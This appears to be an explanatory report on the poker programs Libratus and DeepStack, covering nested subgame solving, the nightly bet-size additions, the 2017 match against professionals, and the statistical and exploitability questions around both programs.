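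## Answering the bet actually made: repeated solving within a hand and what it added

In the tests of safe and unsafe solving, players could use only the few bet sizes in the blueprint. A human opponent can bet any whole number of chips, so a solution computed at the start of the turn may not cover the next bet. Libratus therefore solved a new subgame each time the opponent bet, using the exact amount bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

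### One hand, from the first raise to the river

Libratus had several blueprints and chose among them according to its seat and how the humans had been opening their hands. Suppose the opponent is the dealer and raises to 275, and the blueprint in use contains raises to 250 and 300 (the sizes in this example are illustrative). Libratus treats the raise as one of these, looks up the probabilities for its own cards, and calls. The pot is now 550. On the flop, Libratus checks and the opponent bets 310. Libratus again picks a nearby size, looks up its response, and calls, making the pot 1,170.

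In these two rounds, Libratus also removed very rare actions from the stored probabilities, but more carefully than earlier programs had. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a program that just calls at its first decision with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. If the program drops every probability below 5%, it will call there only with bad hands, which an opponent can easily exploit. Libratus dropped an action only if its probability was below 4% with every hand.

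Libratus always solved subgames to the end of the hand, so it did not solve them this early, as *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) later explained. Solving from the flop would have required merging many cards and bets, and the result would probably have been no better than the blueprint, which treats every hand separately in the first two rounds. Libratus made an exception when nobody could bet again, for example after the opponent had gone all-in, because the rest of the hand is then small enough to solve in any round.

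The fourth public card leaves 1,128 possible pairs of private cards. Libratus now does the following:

1. It works out from the blueprint how likely each player is to hold each pair. The blueprint has probabilities only for the sizes it contains, so the earlier rounding makes these estimates slightly wrong.
2. It draws up a new list of bet sizes for the rest of the hand, with many options at each decision.
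3. It solves the turn and the river together with CFR+, treating every pair separately.
4. It picks an action at random according to the solution's probabilities for the cards it actually holds.

CFR+ ran for 1,000 iterations if the pot was at most 1,600 chips and for 1,900 if it was larger. Big pots matter more, and they are faster to solve because the players have fewer chips left to bet.

Suppose Libratus checks and the opponent bets 700. Libratus builds a second subgame, which begins just after this bet, and solves it with 1,900 iterations because the pot has grown to 1,870. This time it uses safe solving, and the first solution serves as the blueprint. If Libratus calls, it can make its first decision on the river from the second solution, which already covers that round. If the opponent then bets again, Libratus solves a third subgame. It solved a new subgame after every bet, even if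 the amount was already on its list.

For each game, Libratus used 14 processor cores on each of 50 computers in a Pittsburgh supercomputer, and it took 13 seconds per hand on average. Over the whole match against the professionals, solving during play used about 1.5 million core hours, half as much as computing the blueprints.

### The alternative payoff for an unlisted bet

Safe solving needs an alternative payoff for each pair of cards the opponent might hold. If a bet of 700 is not on the list, the previous solution has no such payoffs for it. Libratus could have translated the bet to a nearby size and calculated what a perfect opponent would earn against the translated strategy, but this would have taken a lot of computing, and the payoffs would have been poor because translated strategies are easy to exploit.

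Libratus instead used the value of the best action on the list, which might be a check for one pair of cards and a pot-sized bet for another. The new solution should then give the opponent no reason to prefer the unlisted bet, whatever cards they hold.

The bluffing example shows how this works. The pot is 1, and the caller has a solution for bets of 1 and 2. In that solution the caller calls a bet of 2 a third of the time, so unbeatable cards can earn $1+\tfrac13(2)=\tfrac53$ and worthless cards can earn 0. These are the alternative payoffs. Now the bettor bets 1.5. If the caller calls with probability $c$, the two conditions are

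$$1+1.5c\le\tfrac53\quad\text{and}\quad(1-c)-1.5c\le0,$$

so $c$ must lie between 0.40 and about 0.44. Rounding to the nearest size would give either 1/2 or 1/3, both outside this range. The caller never had to guess which cards the bettor would bet 1.5 with.

The method depends on the list already containing a bet about as good as the new one. Suppose the bettor has only 1.5 chips and the caller's solution contains only a bet of 1. The bettor can then earn 1.5 with unbeatable cards by making the listed bet, and no $c$ meets both conditions, because one requires it to be at most 1/3 and the other at least 0.40. Maxmargin would choose $c=0.375$, which gives both kinds of cards the same excess of 0.0625. The bettor earns 0.8125 on average, compared with 0.8 against the correct calling frequency of 0.40, so the damage here is slight. Brown and Sandholm found that a few near-optimal sizes are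 generally enough to make the payoffs accurate.

Libratus also kept a running total of gifts for each pair of cards the opponent might hold. The totals started at zero after the first solution on the turn. After each later action by the opponent, Libratus added to each total whatever an opponent holding that pair would have given up by that action. In the first version of the example, if the caller calls a bet of 1.5 with probability 0.40, a bettor with unbeatable cards earns 1.6 instead of 5/3. The bettor has given up about 0.07, which Libratus would add to the alternative payoff for those cards in any later subgame.

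### Starting after the bet or before it

Libratus started the new subgame just after the unlisted bet, which Brown and Sandholm call the inexpensive method. Unsafe solving cannot work this way because it requires the probability that the opponent would make the bet with each pair of cards, and a strategy that doesn't contain the bet has no such probabilities.

Their more computationally intensive method goes back one step, to the opponent's decision. It adds the new bet to the opponent's options and solves everything that could follow, including the responses to all the bets the opponent did not make. With unsafe solving, the program can then assume that the opponent followed the earlier strategy up to that decision, and work out which hands the opponent would make the new bet with. But the subgame is larger, and if the opponent's first action of the hand is an unlisted bet, the program has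 to solve the whole game again.

### Random changes to Libratus's own bets

Because Libratus computed its strategy during the hand, it could also vary its own bet sizes from one hand to the next. At the first solution in each hand, it picked a random percentage between 0 and 8, then increased or decreased all its bet sizes by that amount for the rest of the hand. With a pot of 1,170 chips, for example, a pot-sized bet could be anything from 1,076 to 1,264.

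The random changes were meant to force the opponents to keep adapting. If a program always bets the same few fractions of the pot, its opponents can work out a careful response to each one between sessions and reuse it. Brown and Sandholm report no test of how much the changes helped. They were small, so a good response to a pot-sized bet would usually still have been reasonable against one 5% larger.

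### An experiment with one bet size missing

To measure what nested solving gains over action translation, Brown and Sandholm used a version of flop hold'em small enough that they could compute exploitability exactly. Players could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, with only one bet allowed before the flop and up to three on the flop. The program being tested had a strategy for a game without the 0.75 bet, while its opponent could use all three sizes. Neither strategy grouped different hands together.

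When the opponent bet 0.75 of the pot, the program had to translate the bet or solve the rest of the hand. The translation formula treats this bet as half the pot with probability 3/7 and as the full pot with probability 4/7. If the program solved instead, the new solution also lacked the 0.75 bet, so the program had to solve again if the opponent repeated it.

| Method | Start of the new subgame | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
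|---|---|---|
| Action translation | no new subgame | 1,465 |
| Re-solving | after the bet | 150.2 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving | before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | after the bet | 122.0 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | after the bet | 119.1 |

Every form of nested solving cut exploitability by about 90%. A single missing bet size made the translating program lose more than if it had folded every hand. Lisý and Bowling had found similar evidence when they tested a program without card abstraction.

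Brown and Sandholm's main article on Libratus gives only three of these results: 1,465 for translation, 148 for nested unsafe solving and 119 for nested safe solving. These figures make safe solving look better than unsafe solving, but the two subgames started at different points. When both started before the bet, safe solving scored 149.2 and unsafe solving 148.3, practically the same. Safe solving has the advantage here that it can start after the bet, which takes less computation and, with Maxmargin, also gave better results. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm wrote that nested unsafe solving tends to do better on average in practice, though it can sometimes do extremely badly.

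Maxmargin also did better than re-solving in this experiment, whereas re-solving had done better with estimated values in the tests with merged cards. The results probably differ because the estimates were more accurate here, since the strategy merged no cards and lacked only one bet size.

For the same reason, the result probably overstates the benefit of nested solving. In the full game, Libratus's value estimates initially came from a blueprint with very coarse card groups on the turn and river, and its opponents could choose from thousands of unlisted sizes. The experiment also covered only the preflop and the flop, where Libratus still used translation. The gaps between Libratus's listed sizes were much smaller there than the gap between 0.5 and 1, so the error should have been much smaller, but nobody measured it. Even the best version could still be exploited for 119 mbb/g, more than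 twice what professionals consider a sizable winning margin.

### Tests against the previous champion

Brown and Sandholm also tested parts of Libratus in full no-limit hold'em against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 competition between poker programs. The intervals are at the 95% confidence level.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/g) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | −8 ± 15 | −23 to 7 |
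| Blueprint with postprocessing | 18 ± 21 | −3 to 39 |
| Nested solving, only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 | 31 to 87 |
| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 | 35 to 91 |

Postprocessing here means adjustments such as dropping low-probability actions on the turn and river. Some of the improvement from −8 to 18 might disappear against a human, who can adapt to the more predictable play. Libratus used nested solving in those rounds, with no postprocessing.

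In the third version, Libratus used only bets in Baby Tartanian8's own abstraction. Otherwise, Libratus might have won chips merely because its opponent had to translate unfamiliar bets.

Playing enough hands with nested solving to get a precise result would have taken too long. Brown and Sandholm instead had the blueprint play without it, which is fast, and picked turn subgames at random from those hands. For each subgame, they used one solution in place of a great many hands, calculating how much nested solving would improve the expected result over all the private cards the players might hold, weighted by how likely those cards were.

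The intervals for the two blueprint versions both include zero, so neither version clearly beat or lost to Baby Tartanian8. It is also uncertain whether postprocessing helped, since the difference between the two versions is 26 ± 26 if the errors are independent. Both versions with nested solving clearly won, and their intervals lie entirely above the plain blueprint's.

The restricted version's interval overlaps slightly with that of the postprocessed blueprint, from 31 to 39, but the difference between them is not in doubt. If the errors were independent, the difference would be 41 ± 35, and the comparison is more precise than that because both results share the luck of the same blueprint hands. Brown and Sandholm list the results for 200 subgames under both versions, and nested solving did better in 186 of them. The average gain was about 100 mbb per subgame. The gain per hand is smaller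 because many hands end before the turn.

The results for the full and restricted versions are only 4 mbb/g apart, too close to distinguish using the intervals. But the full version did better in 143 of the 200 subgames, a split that would almost never occur by chance if the two versions were equally good. The average difference was only about 9 mbb per subgame, so the extra bet sizes had a real but small effect against this opponent.

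The full version of Libratus did 71 mbb/g better than the plain blueprint. By the central estimates, postprocessing could account for at most 26 of this, and the other 45 came from solving during play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls nested solving the key breakthrough behind superhuman play in this game, and the results against Baby Tartanian8 support that view.

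These results are weaker evidence about how well Libratus answered unusual bets, which was the purpose of solving again after each one. Baby Tartanian8 chose its bets from a short list and never looked for sizes that Libratus might handle badly. A human opponent could try many sizes and repeat whichever ones seemed to work. Much of the measured gain probably came from treating every hand separately on the turn and river instead of using the blueprint's coarse groups.

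## January 2017: the match against four professionals and the nightly additions to the strategy

From January 11 to 30, 2017, the professionals Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands against Libratus at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh, looking for bets that it handled badly. Les and Kim had also played there in 2015, when the humans beat an earlier program, Claudico.

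All four specialise in heads-up no-limit, mostly online, and Brown and Sandholm count them among the ten best players of the game. In *Upping the Ante*, Spice quotes Phil Galfond, a professional with more than $2.3 million in live tournament winnings, who expected to lose decisively to any of them. Betting sites also favoured the humans, putting the odds against Libratus at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 on the opening day (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*).

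### How the match worked

Each player had to play 1,500 hands a day, according to Financial Advisor, or 30,000 each over the match. They played two hands at a time, so Libratus played eight at once. It needed 50 computers for each hand and another 196 to work on additions to the blueprint, a total of 596. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives a figure of about 600. The organisers planned to stop at around 7 p.m. each day, but the players often continued past 10.

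As in the earlier matches with professionals, the players formed pairs and played mirrored deals. One member of each pair played in the casino's public poker room and the other in a separate room. A player who heard how a deal had gone in the other room would have known Libratus's cards.

Mirrored deals remove the luck of getting better cards, but only part of the luck in how a hand develops. Suppose a deal gives one side a pair of aces and the other a pair of kings, and the aces win. If the kings lose all 20,000 chips in both rooms, the humans win 20,000 in one and lose 20,000 in the other, so the deal has no effect on the score. But if the human with the kings loses 20,000 and Libratus loses only 5,000 with them, the humans are 15,000 chips behind on the deal, and skill may have little to do with it. Libratus chooses among its actions at random, and good players also vary their play, so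 the same two strategies could easily produce the opposite result the next time.

The chips had no cash value, so the organisers offered the players a prize pool of $200,000. Brown and Sandholm write that each player was guaranteed $20,000, and that the other $120,000 was divided according to how far each one finished ahead of the player in last place. Players therefore had a reason to save chips even after the team had no chance of winning, although anyone far behind in last place had much less reason, because they would get $20,000 however much more they lost.

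### The result

Libratus won 1,766,250 chips, an average of 147 mbb/g. The last column of the table shows what each player would have earned if the organisers had divided the $120,000 in proportion to the differences in chips.

| Player | Chips lost | Loss (mbb/g) | Prize money (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 | $74,300 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 | $61,200 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 | $44,400 |
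| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 | $20,000 |

The calculated figure for Kim fits the payment of about $75,000 reported in Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017).

Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means that a program with no real advantage would win by this much in only about two such matches out of 10,000. That p-value implies a standard error of around 40 mbb/g, and so a 95% interval for Libratus's true advantage of roughly 70 to 225 mbb/g. Even the low end exceeds the 50 mbb/g that professionals consider a sizable margin. The standard error also implies that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, nearly three times that of limit hold'em, which is why the match had to be so long. Sandholm and the players had agreed to play 50% more hands than in 2015 because 80,000 had not settled the question.

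The p-value treats the hands as independent, with the same odds throughout. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not strictly true, because both sides changed their play during the match. Luck still does not carry over from one hand to the next, since every hand starts with new cards and full stacks. But 147 mbb/g is an average over several versions of Libratus and several human plans, and no single version necessarily had that advantage. The two hands of a mirrored deal are also not independent, but their luck partly cancels, which makes the total more reliable.

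Libratus finished ahead of each player individually, but those results are much less certain. The standard error over each player's 30,000 hands is about 80 mbb/g, and probably more, because mirroring cancels the luck of the cards only in a pair's combined result. Kim's loss of 29 mbb/g is therefore no evidence that Libratus played better than he did, and McAulay's loss is little more than one standard error. Four equally good players would finish this far apart by luck about one time in ten, so it is unclear whether Kim played better than Les.

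The pairs' results are more informative. Engadget reports that Les and McAulay played in the poker room and Kim and Chou in an office upstairs, which leaves two possible pairings. Both pairs lost in either case, by 234 and 61 mbb/g if Les's partner was Chou, or by 161 and 133 mbb/g if it was Kim.

Doug Polk, who had played for the humans in 2015, called the match "an absolute beatdown" and said that the humans had lost at about 2.5 times Claudico's rate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* repeats this, but 2.5 is roughly the ratio of total chips lost. Per hand, the humans lost 1.6 times as much as Claudico had.

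Sandholm concluded that the best AI had surpassed the best humans at strategic reasoning with imperfect information. The match tested this claim in one two-player game, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds after every hand. A spokesman for PokerStars, the largest online poker site, told Financial Advisor that this format was far removed from real games, where players carry their winnings and losses into the next hand and usually face several opponents.

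### The self-improver

On the preflop and the flop, Libratus still usually rounded the opponent's bets. The self-improver, its third module, reduced this rounding by adding new preflop sizes to the blueprint during the match. It worked in a daily cycle:

1. It counted the preflop bet sizes that the four humans had used that day, taking all their hands together.
2. It ranked the sizes by how often the humans had used them and by how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint.
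3. It chose three sizes and began computing an equilibrium response to each.
4. In the morning, it added to the blueprint every size for which the computation had come reasonably close to converging.

Suppose the blueprint contains raises to 250, 300 and 400, and the score for a size is its frequency multiplied by its distance from the nearest of these. The humans have raised to 260 in 400 hands, to 275 in 300 hands and to 340 in 20 hands. The scores are 4,000 for 260, 7,500 for 275 and 800 for 340. The raise to 275 ranks first, although the humans used 260 more often, because Libratus can treat 260 as 250 with little harm.

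Brown and Sandholm chose three sizes a night because their share of the supercomputer could usually solve that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. With 19 nights between the days of play, Libratus could have added at most 57 sizes. In another paper, Brown and Sandholm explain that Libratus computed each response in much the same way as it solved subgames during play, and also used it for nearby bets. After adding 275, for example, it could treat a raise to 277 as 275 instead of choosing between 250 and 300. A subgame that begins preflop contains all four betting rounds, so it takes far longer to solve than one that begins on the turn. Over the whole match, the self-improver used about as much computing as all the solving during play.

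This computation had two versions. The more conservative one gave the opponent a default bet size, called a sibling, in addition to the new one. Without it, the solver would have assumed that an opponent who wanted to raise always used the new size. Suppose a player raises to 275 with very strong hands and to 250 with everything else. If the computation includes only the raise to 275, it treats that raise as coming from all the hands worth raising, including many mediocre ones, and the resulting response is too aggressive against this player. With a sibling included, the opponent in the computation can divide hands between the two sizes, so the response must account for the possibility that a raise to 275 represents a stronger set of hands.

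The riskier version left the sibling out. Brown and Sandholm say that this could count as exploitative, because it assumes something about how the opponent behaves. Libratus used such a response only if the opponent chose that size most of the time. In that case the assumption is nearly correct, since someone who raises to 275 with almost every raising hand cannot be reserving that size for the strongest ones.

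### Repairing a strategy instead of exploiting an opponent

The self-improver used only the bet sizes from the humans' play, whereas programs that learn from an opponent usually look for mistakes to exploit and risk becoming exploitable themselves. *Science AMA Series* (No-Limit-AI and r/Science AMAs, 2017), a public question session with Brown and Sandholm, adds that Libratus never looked at an opponent's cards, even after the opponent had shown them.

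In the bluffing example with a pot of 1, suppose a bettor keeps betting 1.5, a size missing from the caller's strategy. The self-improver would compute the equilibrium response, which is to call 40% of the time. This frequency is right no matter who bets 1.5, so the addition stays useful against other players, which is why Sandholm calls such improvements universal. A program that models its opponent would instead estimate how often this bettor bluffs, and then call every time or never.

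Libratus ranked the bet sizes missing from its abstraction by how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from a known size. The ranking did not depend on whether the bets had won money, so a popular size that lost the professionals chips could still be at the top of the list. Many accounts give a different impression. Communications of the ACM reports that Libratus constantly evaluated how successful its strategies were and changed the unproductive ones. Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University's press office that the algorithm analysed the "holes" that the professionals had found and exploited, but in his technical description a hole is just a bet size missing from the abstraction.

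The method could add a missing preflop bet size, but it did nothing about rounding on the flop. It also could not detect an opponent who had found a weakness involving only bet sizes already in the blueprint.

### How the professionals looked for weaknesses

Each night, the humans also studied the day's hands together at their hotel, using data from Carnegie Mellon, to plan for the next day. They could use the time Libratus took over a decision as a clue, while Brown and Sandholm had agreed that Libratus would ignore how long the humans took. The clue probably didn't help the humans much on the turn and river, where Libratus solved for all its possible private cards at once, so the time it needed did not depend on the cards it held.

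In other ways the conditions were worse than the players were used to, because they lacked the display of opponent statistics that online professionals normally use. McAulay told Engadget that during the day they would suspect Libratus was folding less than before, but could not be sure until they saw the hands in the evening. Meanwhile they kept to their old plan, which he said had cost them a lot of money.

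At first their approach seemed to work. Libratus led for the first three days, but by the end of the sixth the humans were within 50,000 chips of it. That night they decided to reraise before the flop with every hand, which Kim said they would never try online. Les explained that they had reason to think one particular size of reraise would work well against Libratus. They did this all the next day and lost heavily, though Les and Kim say they were also unlucky.

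Engadget credits the nightly repairs for the failure of such attacks, but if the humans first relied on that reraise on the seventh day, the repairs would have come too late to explain why it failed. The self-improver could not have added a response before the eighth day. A simpler explanation is that reraising with every hand puts a lot of chips into the pot with bad cards, and a strategy close to equilibrium gains from that mistake without any adjustment.

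As the match went on, the humans made more of their aggressive moves early in the hand. Sandholm thought they wanted to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus solved each situation precisely. This made sense because Libratus still rounded bets in the early rounds. But the self-improver was adding bet sizes to the preflop, and the more often the humans used a promising size, the more likely it was to be among the next three added.

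Some of the players suspected that Libratus played differently against each of them, and others that it was adapting to them during a session. Engadget reported that both ideas were wrong. Judging by the published method, Libratus did not adapt during a session, because the additions to its strategy came overnight. But the players may have been partly right that it played differently against each of them. If Libratus checked each player's habits separately before using a response computed without a sibling, two players who made the same raise could have faced different strategies.

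About halfway through, Kim told Wired, as quoted in Nautilus, that it felt like playing against someone who was cheating, "like it could see my cards". Kim meant this as a description of how good Libratus was, not as an accusation. Kim later explained that strong humans use one or two bet sizes in a given situation, while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15, including some that Kim had thought made no sense there. Brown and Sandholm similarly said in their question session that humans typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. A player who uses many sizes has to balance strong hands and bluffs separately for each one, which Kim thought was far too complicated for a human to do correctly.

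The four professionals never found a plan that won consistently. Les said that every human opponent would seem easy after Libratus.

The players were also getting tired. On the evening before the last day, Kim told Engadget about playing badly the day before and making big mistakes out of frustration. Les found the waiting hard, because Libratus was slowest in the small pots that make up most of a day's play. Bowling, whose group had solved limit hold'em, doubted that people could play at their best for nearly a month without a break. Some of the 147 mbb/g may reflect fatigue, but the players would have needed to lose much of their usual skill to account for a margin nearly three times the size of a good professional's.

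### How much the nightly additions were worth

Les said that Libratus "just kept improving every single day", and the scores appear to support this. After six days and about 36,000 hands, Libratus led by 50,000 chips, or 14 mbb/g. Over the remaining 84,000 hands it won about 204 mbb/g.

The difference of 190 mbb/g is roughly twice its standard error, so luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. The comparison also exaggerates the change, because it divides the match at the point when the humans were doing best. The humans then spent a day on a plan that failed, and had to play on with little hope of winning and growing fatigue. All of this would have raised Libratus's winnings even if the blueprint had not been changed.

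The additions probably had a smaller effect than the scores suggest. They corrected Libratus's response to a few dozen preflop bet sizes at most, and the blueprint already contained many preflop sizes, so Brown and Sandholm describe the rounding error as small. An added size improved play only in hands where a human used that size or one close to it. The additions may have mattered more because they kept the humans from using the same size day after day once they had found one that worked.

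Brown and Sandholm's main article does not compare Libratus with and without the nightly additions, so readers cannot tell from it what effect the additions had. In a fair test, the professionals would have played against the original blueprint in some hands and the enlarged one in others, without knowing which they faced. That would have left fewer hands for testing whether Libratus could beat them, which was the main question.

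### The unreleased code

The match also could not show how Libratus would do against an opponent who knew its strategy. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in small versions of hold'em and gave no figure for the complete program. Lisý and Bowling's local best response could in principle have provided a lower bound on its exploitability, but it needs a great many hands, each requiring dozens of computers. When someone at the question session asked for a match against another leading program, Brown and Sandholm replied that further matches between programs would be quite expensive and that they saw no point in them after Libratus had beaten the best earlier program and top humans.

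Nobody else could run such a test, because Brown and Sandholm did not release the code. They wrote that people play heads-up no-limit commercially, so the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits. Anyone with the program and enough computing power could have used it to win money online. In the question session, they were fairly optimistic about detecting such programs. A site that catches a program can confiscate all its money, so it only has to catch enough of them to make cheating unprofitable.

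Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, reports that Strategic Machine, a company founded by Sandholm, received an exclusive licence to the technology. Brown and Sandholm disclosed in their article that both had an ownership interest in the company.

To help others reproduce the work, Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main components and offered further data on request. They also arranged a conference demonstration where attendees could take turns playing against Libratus through the interface the professionals had used. Rebuilding the program from the pseudocode would still have been a large project. They said many of the details that made it fast were specific to poker and took a long time to understand and implement correctly. Baby Tartanian8, by contrast, was available to everyone who entered the annual program competition.

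## DeepStack and the meaning of "no fixed strategy", 2016 to 2021

Many descriptions of Libratus credit Sandholm with saying that it has no fixed, built-in strategy, only an algorithm that computes one. The statement appears to come from an announcement that Spice wrote for Carnegie Mellon a week before the match against the professionals. In it, Sandholm says, "We don't write the strategy. We write the algorithm that computes the strategy." The quotation does not include the word "fixed". Sandholm meant that no human had told Libratus how to play.

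Cepheus, the program that solved limit hold'em, also had a strategy that nobody wrote. CFR+ computed it, and Cepheus then used the same probabilities in every hand. A program can therefore fit Sandholm's description and still have a fixed strategy.

The later wording runs together three different claims:

- The program does not store its whole strategy.
- It computes some of its strategy during play.
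- Its strategy changes from hand to hand or from day to day.

A strategy can be computed during play and still be fixed, as long as it doesn't change from hand to hand. In the bluffing example, the right response to a bet of $x$ into a pot of 1 is to call with probability $1/(1+x)$. A caller who looks this probability up in a long list of bet sizes and one who calculates it from the formula after each bet would play identically and be equally exploitable. A caller who calls more often after seeing a bluff doesn't have a fixed strategy, because their response to the same bet depends on earlier hands.

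All three claims are true of Libratus to some extent. The rival program DeepStack computed even more of its play during the hand, but DeepStack's strategy did not change.

### How DeepStack plays

Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague built DeepStack independently of Libratus and at about the same time. DeepStack has no blueprint. Whenever it has to act, it solves a new game that starts from the current pot and public cards, chooses an action, and throws the solution away. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

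Between decisions, DeepStack keeps only two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible pair of private cards. The first is its own range, the probability that it would hold each pair given how it has played so far. The second gives a value for each pair the opponent might hold, which the next re-solve uses as the opponent's alternative payoff. Each value must be high enough that DeepStack can prevent the opponent from earning more, but no higher than what the opponent could have earned by acting differently earlier in the hand.

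The lists change as follows:

1. After its own action, DeepStack takes the opponent's values for that action from the solution it has just computed, and adjusts its range by Bayes' rule.
2. After a new public card, it takes the values that the last solution gives for that card, and removes every pair from its range that the card makes impossible.
3. After an action by the opponent, it changes nothing.

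In the bluffing example, the bettor's range changes with the bettor's action. It starts as half unbeatable cards and half worthless ones. The bettor bets with all the unbeatable cards and half the worthless ones, so the range is two thirds unbeatable and one third worthless after a bet, and entirely worthless after a check.

DeepStack can ignore the opponent's action here for the same reason Libratus could answer an unlisted bet on the turn or river. Each value is already the most the opponent could earn with a given pair of hole cards by any action in the last solution. Moravčík and colleagues proved that a response does not increase exploitability if it keeps the opponent from earning more than that value with any pair. DeepStack uses this method throughout the hand, so it never has to round an opponent's bet to a listed size.

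Early in a hand, the rest of the game is too large to solve, so before the flop and on the flop DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later play. The networks take both players' ranges, the public cards and the size of the pot, and return a value for every pair of private cards for each player. Since the ranges change as CFR improves the strategy, the solver must run the networks again on each iteration.

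To train the turn network, the team generated ten million situations with random cards, pots and ranges and solved them, which took more than 175 core-years. They then used this network to help solve a million flop situations and trained a second network on the results. The training used no games played by humans.

DeepStack also limits the actions it considers at each decision to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This reduces the game it has to solve to about ten million decision points, and a single graphics card solves it in less than five seconds.

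### The error bound

Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on how exploitable continual re-solving can be. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total error in the network's values for a situation, and let $T$ be the number of CFR iterations in each solution. After $d$ re-solves, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon,$$

where $k$ and $j$ are constants that depend on the game.

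The initial solution adds $k/\sqrt T$ to the limit because CFR stops before it reaches an exact equilibrium, and $j\epsilon$ because the network's estimates contain errors. Each re-solve adds another $k/\sqrt T$ and at most $2j\epsilon$. The network's error counts twice because it affects both the values carried over from the last solution and the estimates in the new one. After three re-solves, the limit is $4k/\sqrt T+7j\epsilon$. More iterations reduce the first term, but only a better network can reduce the second.

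Moravčík and colleagues point out that the program that played the professionals did not meet the conditions of this theorem. It considered only a few bet sizes, which voids the guarantee. The proof also requires values based on a best response to DeepStack's previous strategy, but DeepStack carried over the values from its solution, in which neither side is a perfect opponent. This worked better in early tests on smaller games, but no proof covers it. When DeepStack acts first in a round, it also relies heavily on an estimate of the opponent's range, and it loses the protection of re-solving if that estimate is wrong. The theorem supports the method but gives no figure for how exploitable DeepStack was.

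### DeepStack against professionals

With help from the International Federation of Poker, the team recruited 33 players from 17 countries who described themselves as professionals. Each had four weeks in November and December 2016 to play 3,000 hands. Eleven players finished, one of them late, and the best three of the eleven received prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g. The team also used AIVAT, which estimates how much each new card and each of DeepStack's random choices changed its expected winnings, and subtracts that amount. The adjusted figure was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Without AIVAT, the same precision would take about 30 times as many hands.

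DeepStack won an estimated 394 mbb/g against the 11 players who finished, as measured by AIVAT, and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, who won 515 mbb/g in actual chips. The AIVAT estimate, which corrects for luck, puts DeepStack ahead of him by 70 ± 119 mbb/g. Phil Laak, one of the two professionals who had narrowly beaten Polaris in 2007, lost an estimated 212 mbb/g.

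The players varied widely in skill. Two of those who finished lost about 1,000 mbb/g, and even the low ends of their confidence intervals are above the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. Another lost 618. The remaining eight lost an average of 212, so DeepStack's advantage over strong professionals was probably much smaller than its overall result suggests.

The team also tested DeepStack with local best response, which had won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each of the competition programs. It lost to DeepStack in all four versions of the test, by 383 to 775 mbb/g. One version concentrated on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its networks. The tests revealed no weakness in DeepStack, but they can't show that it was close to equilibrium, since the program without card abstraction had also won two versions before losing a third heavily.

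This test required DeepStack's action probabilities for every pair of private cards it might hold, which the team could get by running its solver. The solver gives the same probabilities whenever the situation is the same, and only the final choice of action is random. Moravčík and colleagues therefore call DeepStack's strategy "static, albeit stochastic". DeepStack also saved its preflop solutions and reused them when the same bets recurred, which made it faster without changing how it played.

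DeepStack computed its strategy during play, but the strategy was still fixed. With unlimited time, someone could run the solver at every information set, write down all the probabilities, and measure the resulting strategy's exploitability, as Bowling and colleagues did for Cepheus.

### Which program came first

DeepStack played its last games a month before Libratus began its match. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker Next Up Everything Else* reports that the Alberta team announced DeepStack was the first program to beat professional players. But Carnegie Mellon University claimed that Libratus was the first to beat the best human players. Brown and Sandholm likewise called it the first program to defeat top professionals, and the only one at the time of writing.

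Financial Advisor's *A Computer Just Beat Poker Pros Achieving a Major AI Milestone* called the question "a matter of debate". Sandholm told the reporter that Libratus had played better professionals than DeepStack had, and Michael Bowling, the head of the Alberta group, agreed. DeepStack's margin was more than three times as large as Libratus's, but because their opponents were so different, this doesn't show that DeepStack was the stronger program.

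Brown and Sandholm add that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs head-to-head. In December 2017, Carnegie Mellon University still pointed out that DeepStack had not faced top professionals. Moravčík and colleagues note that Libratus recomputed its play only near the end of a hand and relied on an abstraction before that.

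The two claims are compatible because DeepStack was the first to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin, and Libratus was the first to beat leading specialists. Each program also passed a test that the other had not taken. Libratus beat the 2016 competition winner, and DeepStack withstood a direct search for weaknesses in the full game.

### Why exploitability does not fit a program with memory

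Researchers could search for weaknesses in DeepStack because its strategy was fixed. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to judge a program whose play may depend on earlier hands. Four of the six researchers who wrote it had worked on DeepStack.

Exploitability measures one strategy in one hand. If a program retains information from earlier hands, it may use different probabilities when the same situation recurs, so there may be no single strategy to measure. Researchers had often dealt with this by querying the program for its probabilities at every information set, combining them into a table, and computing the table's exploitability. Šustr and colleagues use a small game to show that the result can be wrong.

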